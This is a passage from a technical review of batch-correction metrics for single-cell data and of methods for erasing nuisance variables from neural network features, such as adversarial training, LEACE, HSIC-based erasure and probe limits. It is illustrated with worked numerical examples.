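Luecken and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index, which Antonsson and Melsted used to compare clusterings, to compare clusters in the corrected data with known cell types. They try 20 clustering resolutions and keep the one that agrees best with the labels, which is generous because an analyst without labels could not make that choice. They also compute LISI and silhouette width using cell types instead of batches, so good separation is the goal.

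Three of their scores don't use cell-type labels. One checks whether the most variable genes in each batch remain the most variable. Another checks whether cells keep their order along a path of development. The third compares the share of variance that the cell cycle explains before and after correction, using a reference set of genes whose activity changes as cells divide. If this share falls from 5% to 3%, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. All three use the uncorrected data within each batch as the ground truth.

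The overall scIB score is 60% conservation and 40% batch removal. Before averaging, Luecken and colleagues rescale each measure so that the worst result in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. A method can therefore score 1 on batch removal by doing best among those compared, even if batch effects remain.

### Good scores for bad corrections

Suppose again that T cells make up 80% of batch 1 and 20% of an equally large batch 2, that the rest are B cells, and that there is no batch effect. About eight of a T cell's ten nearest neighbours will come from batch 1, because most T cells are there, which gives a LISI of 1.47 (second row of the table). A method that merged the T cells with the B cells would bring the average neighbourhood to five neighbours from each batch and LISI close to its maximum of 2, even though it had wrongly erased the difference between the cell types.

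Running the test within each cell type avoids this problem, because it compares a T cell's neighbours with the batch mixture among T cells. This in effect tests for conditional independence, with cell type as Y, whereas running it on all cells together tests for marginal independence. *Systems spatiotemporal dynamics of traumatic brain injury at single-cell resolution* runs kBET within cell types, citing Büttner and colleagues' finding that the test rejects more often on whole datasets when cell types vary in frequency. *cKBET* (Zhao, Guo and Li, 2023) proposes a variant for data with unbalanced cell types. scIB runs kBET and batch silhouette within cell types, but runs LISI and principal component regression on all cells together.

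Even within a cell type, some differences between batches are biological. Luecken and colleagues combined lung datasets from two locations, the airways and the parenchyma, where gas exchange takes place. Endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, function differently in the two. Seurat and BBKNN merged the two groups of endothelial cells, while another method, Scanorama, kept them apart. If both groups are labeled only "endothelial cell", merging them improves the mixing scores without lowering the conservation scores that rely on that label.

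This trade-off appeared throughout the benchmark. Giving every gene the same variance before correction raised the batch-removal score in 79% of comparisons and lowered the conservation score in 72%. In tasks using data on which parts of the genome are accessible, summarising the data by gene gave an average batch-removal score of 0.66 and an average conservation score of 0.39. With a finer description of the genome, the scores were 0.50 and 0.61. Losing biological detail apparently made the batches easier to mix.

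**Nested batches** mislead the silhouette score. Suppose two laboratories each process two batches of a single cell type. A cell is on average 1 unit from the other cells in its own batch and from those in its laboratory's other batch, but 10 units from both batches of the other laboratory. Then a = b = 1 and s = 0, so the batch silhouette score is a perfect 1 although the laboratories are far apart. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, call this the nearest-cluster issue. Their alternative, BRAS, averages the distance over all the other batches. In this example b becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, s becomes 6/7, and the score falls to 0.14. (By default, BRAS also measures distance by the angle between cells, which made it more sensitive.)

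Rautenstrauch and Ohler compared versions of the same data that they had corrected to different degrees. On 24,704 bone-marrow cells from four donors at two sites, silhouette scores were better for versions with stronger batch effects. On an atlas of healthy breast tissue from 82 donors, the silhouette score ranked the uncorrected version first, the partly corrected version second and the well-corrected version last. It ranked the versions of a lung atlas correctly, but their scores differed little. BRAS ranked the versions correctly on all three datasets, as did a form of LISI computed within cell types.

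These rankings of real data rely on Rautenstrauch and Ohler's judgement of which version was best, but BRAS and the modified LISI also correctly ranked simulated data, where the strength of the batch effect was known. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouette scores to measure batch removal. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that points to the same weakness. Scanorama had the highest batch silhouette score on a lung atlas, although its plot suggested that batch effects remained.

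### Labels used to fit and to grade

In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) built Islander, a network meant to score well without being useful. Islander is a small classifier that learns to predict each cell's annotated type, and the 16 numbers in its last hidden layer serve as the embedding. It makes no explicit attempt to correct for batch. Wang and colleagues trained it on every cell and then graded it with the same labels.

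Islander was tested on 11 atlases. The table gives results for one of them, a fetal lung atlas with 71,752 cells, 29 batches and 144 cell types. scANVI and scPoli are correction methods that also use cell-type labels.

| | Batch removal | Conservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, uncorrected | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| scVI | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| scANVI | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
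| scPoli | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Islander | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Wang and colleagues write that Islander outperformed the other methods across all 12 metrics, but on this atlas it led only on conservation. Its high conservation score is misleading, because the embedding distorts the biology. Islander split the lung's fibroblasts, which form a continuum of subtypes, into separate islands, and it obscured the order of development. The islands also moved each time the researchers retrained the network. Over three runs, as many as 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the airway fibroblasts.

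The problem became clear when Wang and colleagues graded the same embeddings with 14 broad cell types instead of 144 narrow ones. Islander's best run then scored 0.523 overall, below the uncorrected principal components (0.557) and scVI (0.701).

Wang and colleagues also propose a new score, scGraph. For each batch, it measures the distances between the centres of the cell types, using principal components, then averages these distances over batches. The score is the correlation between the averaged distances and those in the embedding, with more weight on nearby types. Islander scored −0.01 on the fetal lung atlas, while every other method scored between 0.33 and 0.69. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scGraph may favour embeddings that resemble principal components, and that it suits data where differences between batches are biologically meaningful. The batches in this atlas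 do differ in that way, because they came from different stages of development.

### When the scores disagree

If several scores all measured the batch effect, they should all improve as the effect gets weaker. Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, tested this by blending uncorrected and corrected data:

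blend = (1 − p) × uncorrected + p × corrected

They raised p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and generated 50 datasets with slight random variation at each step. They then calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the amount of batch effect left. A value of 1 means the metric followed the batch effect perfectly.

| | Colon tissue, 107 samples | Cancer cell line, 10 samples | Mouse stem cells, 469 cells | Pancreas, 6,321 cells |
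|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies–Bouldin index | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| F-score | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Guided principal components | 0.963 | −0.605 | 0.271 | −0.742 |
| CellMixS | not tested | not tested | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| kBET | not tested | not tested | 0.503 | 0.277 |

The Davies–Bouldin index and the F-score compare distances within and between batches. *CellMixS* compares a cell's distances to its neighbours from each batch. On the pancreas data, kBET's rejection rate stayed close to 1 at every step, so it could not distinguish corrected from uncorrected data. The score from guided principal component analysis, which Oytam and colleagues used to detect batch effects, sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

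kBET's failure may have come partly from how Laiho and colleagues used it. They seem to have run it on all the cells together, and the pancreas data have 13 cell types from four technologies. If the mixture of cell types differs between technologies, kBET can reject even after a perfect correction.

The blends also assume that the corrected data are close to the truth. For single cells, Harmony produced the corrected version, so a metric did well if it followed a straight path from the raw data to Harmony's output. Laiho and colleagues note that a cell's neighbours can stay much the same along such a path while the overall distances change steadily, which would favour metrics based on overall distances.

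Laiho and colleagues did not test LISI or the silhouette score, but the Davies–Bouldin index resembles the silhouette score, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler reject. The two results are compatible. The index compares each batch only with the one least separated from it, so, like the silhouette score, it could presumably be misleading when two laboratories each have two overlapping batches. Laiho and colleagues' blends weaken every difference between batches at the same rate, so they don't specifically test for this problem.

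### The case for a suite of scores

Luecken and colleagues argue that no method can rank highly in their benchmark by doing well on a single score. For example, BBKNN gives every cell neighbours from every batch, which is close to what LISI measures, but the other scores limit how much this helps its overall ranking. They also report that a different way of combining the scores produced nearly the same ranking of methods, with a rank correlation above 0.96 on every task. This supports their way of combining the scores, but it can't reveal a flaw that many of the scores share, such as reliance on the same cell-type labels.

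Islander is weaker evidence against scIB than it first appears. The 12 metrics that Wang and colleagues used did not include the three label-free ones that Luecken and colleagues had added to capture biology that labels miss. One of those three, the score for development, might have caught the damage to the fetal lung data. Wang and colleagues' tables, which report scores for batch removal separately from scores for preserving biology, also show that Islander was not the best at removing batch effects.

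Reference genes, such as those used in the cell-cycle score, provide another check that doesn't depend on cell-type labels. A correction that removed all differences between cells would mix the batches well but lose the cell-cycle signal. However, the check covers only the biology that the chosen genes reflect.

Replicates can provide a known correct result for testing these scores. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis* describes tests of kBET and principal component regression on two samples of the same cell type, with a deliberately introduced batch effect. Since the samples should be biologically alike, they should mix well after correction.

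Zhao, Song and colleagues used a looser version of this check with two samples from healthy people in a liver cancer dataset. Before correction, 470 genes differed between the samples. Their own method, scCobra, reduced this to 30, and scVI to 66. But two healthy people do differ, so zero is not necessarily the target, and a method that erased everything would reach zero. The check should therefore be paired with a test for overcorrection, such as Antonsson and Melsted's random false batches.

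### Foundation models without retraining

A single-cell foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on many cells, often by hiding the activity levels of some genes and training the network to predict them. Two prominent examples are Geneformer, which receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, and scGPT, which receives activity levels sorted into 50 bins. If their embeddings already ignored technical differences, researchers would not need to correct each new dataset.

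Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, 2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT zero-shot, meaning without further training, on five datasets. On pancreas data, the models could generally combine experiments that used the same technique, but not experiments that used different ones. Geneformer ranked last for batch mixing, and batch explained a larger share of the variance in its embeddings than in the original data. scGPT outperformed Harmony on one complex dataset and scVI on another, but its pretraining data included both datasets.

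A baseline that selected the 2,000 most variable genes got the best batch scores on all five datasets, although the plots suggested otherwise. Kedzierska and colleagues attribute the mismatch to calculating the scores in all the dimensions of each embedding, while the plots show only two. When they reduced the dimensions before scoring, the foundation models still did worse than Harmony and scVI. That comparison is more convincing than the original ranking, which put a method with no explicit batch correction first.

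Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, tested more models, in versions released before December 2025. Without retraining, all of them scored below Harmony and another specialised method, ResPAN. In another comparison, using each model's default settings, scGPT beat Harmony on 2 of 11 datasets. Only Harmony and ResPAN averaged a higher score than the uncorrected data. This overall score combines batch removal with conservation of biology, and on large datasets the foundation models scored lower partly because they preserved less biology than the raw data.

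Wang and colleagues' fetal lung results show the same pattern. scGPT scored 0.52 for batch removal, slightly above the 0.47 for uncorrected principal components, but its conservation score was lower than theirs, at 0.47 against 0.63. Further training on the same dataset (fine-tuning) raised scGPT's scores to 0.62 for batch removal and 0.56 for conservation.

*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports more favourable results for larger versions of Geneformer. Their cell embeddings were robust to differences in the reference genome, the preprocessing software and the way cells were preserved. They were less robust when the same samples went through both single-cell sequencing and single-nucleus sequencing, which detects fewer genes. Even so, the models' embeddings, without retraining, clustered cells by type better than the original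 data did, whether or not common batch corrections had been applied to that data.

Fine-tuning Geneformer on only the single-cell data to recognise cell types made the single-nucleus data cluster mainly by cell type. This is a harder test than the one Islander passed, because fine-tuning did not include the single-nucleus data.

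## How are nuisance variables removed from a network's features?

A network's features form a table with a row for each scan and a column for each feature, so a researcher could run ComBat on them. Machine learning researchers have also developed their own methods, which either train the network to keep site information out of its features or edit the features after the network produces them. Editing requires only the features and the site labels, so it suits people who download a large model and can't retrain it.

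### Training against a site classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues introduced the best-known training method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016). They had labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another, and wanted a classifier that would work on both. Their network has three parts. An encoder turns the input X into features Z, a label predictor estimates Y from Z, and a site classifier estimates S from Z. If L_Y and L_S are the losses of the two predictors, the objective is

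L_Y − λL_S

The encoder and the label predictor learn to minimize this quantity, while the site classifier learns to maximize it by minimizing its own loss. The encoder therefore learns features that help predict the label but not the site. λ sets the balance between these two goals.

Gradient reversal lets ordinary training software train the encoder and the site classifier together. The software works backwards from the loss to calculate how each weight should change. Ganin and colleagues inserted a layer between the encoder and the site classifier that passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the backward signal by −λ. The site classifier then improves as usual, while the encoder changes in the direction that makes the site harder to predict.

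Suppose raising one of the encoder's weights would lower the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the site loss at a rate of 0.5. The weight contributes to a feature that helps predict both the label and the site. Raising it changes the objective at a rate of −0.2 + 0.5λ. With λ = 1 this is +0.3, so training lowers the weight and loses some accuracy on the label. With λ = 0.2 it is −0.1, so training raises the weight and leaves more site information in the features.

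With an ideal site classifier, this procedure would target marginal independence. The lowest log loss that any classifier can achieve is H(S | Z), the uncertainty about the site that remains once Z is known. The mutual information between Z and S is

I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

which is zero only if Z and S are independent. Since H(S) is fixed, the encoder would be minimising L_Y + λI(Z; S). But a real classifier's loss is higher than the ideal one, so H(S) − L_S underestimates the information in Z. The encoder can shrink this estimate by defeating one particular classifier, and a newly trained one can often recover the site.

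Gradient reversal can also reward the encoder more for misleading the site classifier than for hiding the site. With two sites, a classifier that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, while one that gives the correct site a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The encoder is trained to raise this loss, so it gains more when the classifier is wrong than when it is unsure. But if the classifier is always wrong, the features still reveal the site, because swapping its two answers would make it always right.

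Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete avoided this in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (2021), which adapted the approach to brain MRI. They alternated between training the network to predict age, training a classifier to identify the scanner, and changing the encoder so that the classifier gave every scanner the same probability. In the two-site example, their penalty is 0.69 for equal probabilities and 1.20 for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so the encoder is penalised more for misleading the classifier than for leaving it undecided.

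They also considered datasets with different age ranges, where making the features independent of the scanner would remove some information about age, just as ComBat without covariates does. They therefore applied the scanner penalty only to people in the age range that the datasets share, which is similar to Bridgeford and colleagues' use of matching.

### Penalising information without an adversary

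Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, argue that the contest between encoder and classifier is unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive. They replace it with a penalty calculated directly from the network. Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2019), in *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization*, applied this idea to brain scans. An adversary underestimates the information about S, but their penalty comes from an upper bound:

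I(Z; S) ≤ −E[log p(X | Z, S)] + E[KL(q(Z | X) ‖ q(Z))] − H(X | S)

Here q(Z | X) is the encoder, and p(X | Z, S) is a decoder that reconstructs the scan from Z and the site label. The first term is the decoder's error. The second is how much information Z contains about the scan. The third is a constant that measures how much scans from the same site vary.

The bound holds because Z is computed from X alone, so I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S). This is the information Z contains about the scan minus the information it still adds about the scan once the site is known. The second term of the bound is I(Z; X). The subtracted part, I(Z; X | S), equals H(X | S) minus the uncertainty about the scan that remains given Z and S, and the decoder's error is never less than that uncertainty.

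For example, let a scan consist of two independent coin flips, one for anatomy and one for site. Then H(X | S) is 1 bit, and the terms (in bits) are:

| Contents of Z | Decoder's error | Information about the scan | Constant | Bound on I(Z; S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and site | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Anatomy only | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

As in scVI, storing the site in Z adds a penalty (here, one bit) and doesn't help the decoder. The bound alone doesn't favour a representation that stores anatomy over an empty one, so the full objective puts extra weight on the decoder's error.

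Moyer and colleagues tested the method on 15 people, each scanned on two machines with two protocols, and treated the four combinations as four sites. They trained the network on small patches from nine people, without indicating which patches showed the same brain. They used a tenth person for validation and tested on the matched scans of the other five. To harmonize a scan, they encoded it, then decoded it with the label of the target site. In all six directions tested, the results were closer to the real target scans than those of an earlier method.

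They then trained a new classifier to identify a patch's site from Z, and the table shows its accuracy. "Compression" is the standard penalty that keeps Z close to a fixed distribution, as in scVI.

| Sites to tell apart | Guessing | Full method | Without the information penalty | Without the penalty or compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma 30 and Connectom 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
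| Prisma 30 and Prisma 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Prisma 30 and Connectom 60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| All four | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The classifier did better than guessing in three of the four rows, and the new penalty contributed less than ordinary compression did. The upper bound is little help here because H(X | S) is unknown for real scans, so nobody can calculate how close the bound is to zero. The experiment also isn't a clean test of whether the method works without an adversary, because the full method also trained one on the redrawn patches.

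### Projecting the site out of finished features

Suppose that a network is already trained and a linear probe can predict the site from its features. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), removes whatever the probe uses and then repeats the process:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict S from Z, and let w be its list of weights.
2. Remove the component of Z along w, by replacing Z with Z − w(wᵀZ)/(wᵀw).
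3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until it does no better than guessing.

This can remove far more than necessary. A small example has two features:

Z₁ = U + S + E
Z₂ = U

U is anatomy, S is the site (+1 or −1 with equal probability), and E is noise. All three are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The features therefore have variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Only Z₁ has a different mean at each site.

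A least-squares classifier would use Z₁ − Z₂, because subtracting Z₂ cancels the anatomy and makes the site easier to predict. Projecting out this direction replaces both features with their average, (Z₁ + Z₂)/2. That average still contains S/2, so a second classifier can predict the site. Removing the direction the second classifier uses leaves no information in either feature. A researcher who noticed that only Z₁ differs between sites could instead set Z₁ to zero and keep Z₂, but this would also discard the noise E and the copy of the anatomy in Z₁.

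*LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest change that works. Belrose and colleagues show that a linear map P makes the features linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_ZS = 0, where Σ_ZS is the covariance between the features and the site. Among all such maps, they choose the one that minimises the mean squared change to the features:

r(z) = z − W⁺ P_WΣ W (z − E[Z])

The whitening matrix W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ reverses this. P_WΣ projects onto the directions WΣ_ZS, in which the whitened features vary with the site. The formula centres and whitens the features, isolates the part correlated with the site, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

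With a yes-or-no site variable and an invertible feature covariance Σ, the formula simplifies. If σ is the vector of covariances between the features and S, LEACE multiplies the centred features by

I − σσᵀΣ⁻¹ / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

In the example, σ = (1, 0) and σᵀΣ⁻¹ = (½, −½), so both rows of the matrix are (0, 1) and both features become Z₂. LEACE thus replaces Z₁ with its best linear prediction from Z₂, which here is the anatomy U. This removes S + E from Z₁, a change with a mean square of 2.

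| Edit | Z₁ becomes | Z₂ becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Set Z₁ to zero | 0 | U | 3 |
| LEACE | U | U | 2 |
| Subtract the known site's mean | U + E | U | 1 |

The last row is a version that Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. It regresses the features on the site and adds the overall mean to the residuals, which is the same as giving every site a common mean. It changes the features least, but like ComBat, it requires a site label for every scan. Ordinary LEACE requires site labels only for fitting, and can then edit a scan of unknown origin. However, it discards E, because it can't separate S from E in a new scan.

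The methods differed greatly on real features. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the features of the language model BERT. LEACE reduced the number of independent dimensions by 17. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection reduced it by 360, almost half of BERT's 768, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

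They also removed gender from BERT's features for short biographies. A logistic classifier could then identify gender no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing S at one layer may not keep it out of later layers, because the features may still contain a nonlinear trace of S that a later layer could turn into a linear one. Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which fits LEACE at the first layer, passes the edited features to the second, fits LEACE again, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network could fail, because each edit changes the features that the next layer receives.

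They compared this with SAL, a method that also guarantees linear guardedness but removes the site directions without allowing for correlations between features, like setting Z₁ to zero in the example. When they scrubbed parts of speech from a language model with 13 billion parameters, its prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.26 with SAL. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Someone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depended on parts of speech. At some layers, however, LEACE made the features grow until the model failed, so they had to blend it with SAL.

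### Measuring dependence that a linear method misses

LEACE changes nothing if the sites already have equal means. In the earlier example of two brain regions that were correlated at site A but not at site B, Σ_ZS is zero, so LEACE would return the features unchanged. Removing this kind of site difference requires a measure of dependence that isn't limited to means.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between the features Z and the nuisance variable S. Covariance measures whether Z and S rise and fall together. HSIC extends this to f(Z) and g(S), for all functions f and g in a large family of smooth functions, and adds up the squared covariances along separate directions. A similarity function called a kernel defines the family. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent.

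Nobody has to list the functions, because HSIC can be estimated from similarities between pairs of cases:

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity between the features of each pair of examples, L contains the similarity between their site labels, and H subtracts averages. With two equally common sites, and L equal to 1 for a pair from the same site and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average feature similarity within sites and between sites.

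Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability at site A and always 0 at site B, so its mean is 0 at both sites. A linear kernel, which multiplies the two values, gives an average similarity of 0 both within and between sites, so HSIC is 0. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/2) gives an average of 0.78 within sites and 0.61 between them, so HSIC is about 0.044, which reveals the dependence.

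### Obliviator and the price of erasure

Earlier kernel methods mapped the features into the space that a kernel defines and erased S linearly there. This protects against predictors that are linear in that space, but not against others. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead train a small network whose output has as little dependence on S as possible. Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds. If Z₀ is the original features and Zᵢ is the output of round i, each round has two steps:

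1. Train an encoder to minimise HSIC(Zᵢ, S) − aHSIC(Zᵢ, Z₀) − bHSIC(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁) − cHSIC(Zᵢ, Y). The subtracted terms reward the encoder for keeping information about the original features, the previous round's features and the label.
2. Find smooth functions of Zᵢ that have no covariance with any smooth function of S in the chosen family, but as much as possible with the things worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

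The weights a, b and c are positive. The researchers drop the last term when they have no task labels. In their tests, a single encoder trained without the rounds or the second step never reached full erasure.

Akbari and colleagues used the biographies, with gender as S, and two sets of tweets, with dialect as S. The tweet task was to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. After the best earlier method was applied to features from a version of BERT trained further for each task, probes could still predict S 12 to 14 percentage points better than guessing. With features from the standard BERT, they did 8 to 12 points better than guessing. Obliviator brought the probes' accuracy close to guessing in every case.

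Obliviator erases gradually, so it also produces a curve showing how much task accuracy remains at each level of erasure. One experiment varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were associated in the sample. In the 80% column, one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The table shows how often a classifier predicted sentiment correctly.

| Probe's accuracy for dialect | 50% (balanced) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
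|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy by less than 1 point in the balanced sample and by nearly 15 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to poorer estimates of HSIC in skewed samples, but better estimates wouldn't remove the conflict between hiding dialect and preserving sentiment. In the 80% sample, dialect can be guessed correctly from sentiment alone for four tweets in five, so features that hide dialect can't also record sentiment accurately. The same problem arises when removing information about the hospital from features if one hospital has most of the pneumonia cases.

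Removing gender from the biography features of a larger language model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, reduced profession accuracy only slightly when profession labels guided the erasure. The loss of accuracy therefore also depends partly on how a particular network has mixed gender and profession information.

Obliviator directly targets independence but doesn't guarantee it. Training may stop at a poor solution, and Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

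### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, argue that Obliviator uses HSIC to measure how much information is preserved, which HSIC does badly. HSIC is good at detecting whether any dependence exists, but a high value doesn't mean that one variable preserves most of the information in another. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 loses no information, yet it can reduce HSIC almost to zero. Obliviator normalises its features, which prevents this failure but doesn't make HSIC a measure of information.

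They keep HSIC for removing S and use reconstruction for everything else. An encoder e turns the original features Z into edited features e(Z), and a decoder d tries to recover Z from e(Z) and S. The loss is

‖Z − d(e(Z), S)‖² + λHSIC(e(Z), S)

This closely resembles Moyer and colleagues' design but uses HSIC instead of the information penalty. The new part is a proof about the case where both terms reach their ideal values. Suppose Z is determined by S and some other content U, different combinations of S and U always give different features, and U and S are independent. If the reconstruction is perfect and e(Z) is independent of S, then e(Z) keeps all the information in U, and no other edit of Z that is independent of S can keep more. The formal proof covers discrete variables.

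The assumption that U and S are independent fails whenever hospitals treat different mixes of patients, because U includes the disease. Simai and colleagues simulated this by making S depend, to varying degrees, on one of three components of U. A probe's accuracy in predicting S stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated components survived almost intact, but the related one became harder to recover as its link with S grew stronger. Losing that component would be overcorrection if it represented a disease.

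On BERT's features for the biographies, the method lowered the accuracy of predicting gender to 56%, where guessing gives 53.7%, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it had the profession labels. The results for both methods are somewhat better than a typical run would give, because the researchers trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

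They also tested whether the tweets' features still depended on dialect by comparing HSIC with its values after shuffling the dialect labels. The test never detected dependence in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples for one task and 10 of 20 for the other. Dialect was therefore much harder to detect than before, when the test found it every time, but the features still depended on it and the ideal conditions of the proof didn't hold.

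The decoder can also produce a counterpart of each case by combining its edited features with a different value of S, much as scVI decodes a cell with another batch label. In the simulation, where the true counterpart was known, the squared error rose from 0.011 when U and S were independent to 0.206 when U completely determined S. A classifier assigned every generated counterpart to the new group in both settings, so its output didn't reflect the difference in accuracy.

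### How these methods compare with harmonization

Both harmonization and erasure make the sites' distributions more alike. They differ in which aspects they match:

| Aspect matched across sites | Methods for measurements | Methods for network features |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subtracting batch averages | Nullspace projection, LEACE |
| Means and variances | ComBat | None of those described here |
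| Means and covariances | CovBat, approximately | Mean and covariance matching |
| Whole distributions | scVI, approximately | Domain-adversarial training, information penalties, Obliviator, reconstruction plus independence |

The last row lists what the methods are meant to achieve, since none guarantees a complete match in practice. LEACE guarantees equal means on the data used to fit it, but it doesn't correct the differences in variance that ComBat would.

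Matching more statistics between two groups' features can reduce accuracy on the main task. Simai and colleagues tested two simple methods that convert the features of women's biographies to resemble those of men's, and then gave the results to a profession classifier trained on the original features. When they matched only the means, a gender classifier accepted more than 99% of the conversions. Matching the covariances as well lowered the accuracy for profession by 4 to 6 points in all three language models tested, for example from 78.2% to 74.0% with BERT. A hospital that edits the features of an existing diagnostic model could see a similar drop in accuracy unless it also retrains the part that makes the diagnosis.

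ComBat can also protect the diagnosis as a covariate, which the erasure methods cannot do in their standard form. LEACE removes all differences in means between hospitals, whatever their cause, and adversarial and HSIC penalties discourage every difference they can detect. Obliviator can favor features that predict the diagnosis, but its penalty still discourages features that reflect a higher rate of disease at one hospital. Erasing S separately within each diagnosis avoids this conflict but leaves the hospitals distinguishable overall.

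## Does a failed probe show that the variable is gone?

After editing a network's features, researchers usually train a probe to check whether S is still there. If the probe does no better than guessing, that kind of predictor did not find S with that much training data. A different kind of predictor, or the same kind trained on more data, might still find it.

Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 at two equally common sites, but its variance is 1 at site A and 4 at site B. A logistic probe multiplies the feature by a weight and converts the result into a probability. Because the means are equal, the best weight is zero, so the probe gives every scan a 50% chance of coming from each site.

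The squared feature does reveal the site, since values far from 0 in either direction are more common at B. Guessing "site B" for values more than 1.36 from 0, and "site A" otherwise, is right for 83% of the scans from A and 50% of those from B, or 66% overall.

Even a single cut-off on the original feature predicts the site better than guessing. Calling everything above 1.36 "site B" is right for 91% of the scans from A and 25% of those from B, or 58% overall. This is consistent with linear guardedness, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. AUROC would miss the difference too. It is exactly 0.5 here, because a value from B is as likely to be above a value from A as below it. The genomics tests that compare each batch's spread as well as its average would easily detect the difference.

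### Signals that linear probes miss

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this problem in an autoencoder small enough to trace in full. It compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Each feature is present 10% of the time and is otherwise zero. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the other 15.

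They first froze the encoder, the part of the network that computes the hidden numbers. B's output then predicted whether B was present at about chance level (AUROC 0.504), but a linear probe of the hidden numbers still scored 0.867, so the network had kept the information about B. Restoring a single saved parameter, the bias of B's output, brought that output's AUROC back to 0.820.

When the encoder could change as well, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank to about a hundredth of its original size. The table gives AUROCs for detecting B, averaged over 30 networks. The tree probe combines many decision trees. The added noise is a tenth of the hidden numbers' typical size before suppression.

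| | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder unchanged | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Encoder trained along with the outputs | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Encoder trained only for the other 15 outputs | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |

In the last row, B faded even without any penalty on its own output. B is unrelated to the other features, so its trace in the four shared numbers adds error to the reconstruction of those features, and training reduces the trace. In the paper's simplified analysis, this added error is proportional to the square of the trace's size. The pressure to remove B therefore weakens as the trace shrinks, which helps to explain why some of it survives.

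The scores of 0.72 are a poor guide to larger networks. In about a fifth of the inputs, none of the other 15 features is present. The hidden numbers are then exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it, so a tree can detect B by checking for zeros. That alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69, and it probably explains most of the tree probe's success. Features computed from scans are unlikely to reveal a variable so clearly. Samanta and colleagues also chose the target themselves and made it independent of everything else, whereas the hospital a scan comes from is rarely independent of other variables.

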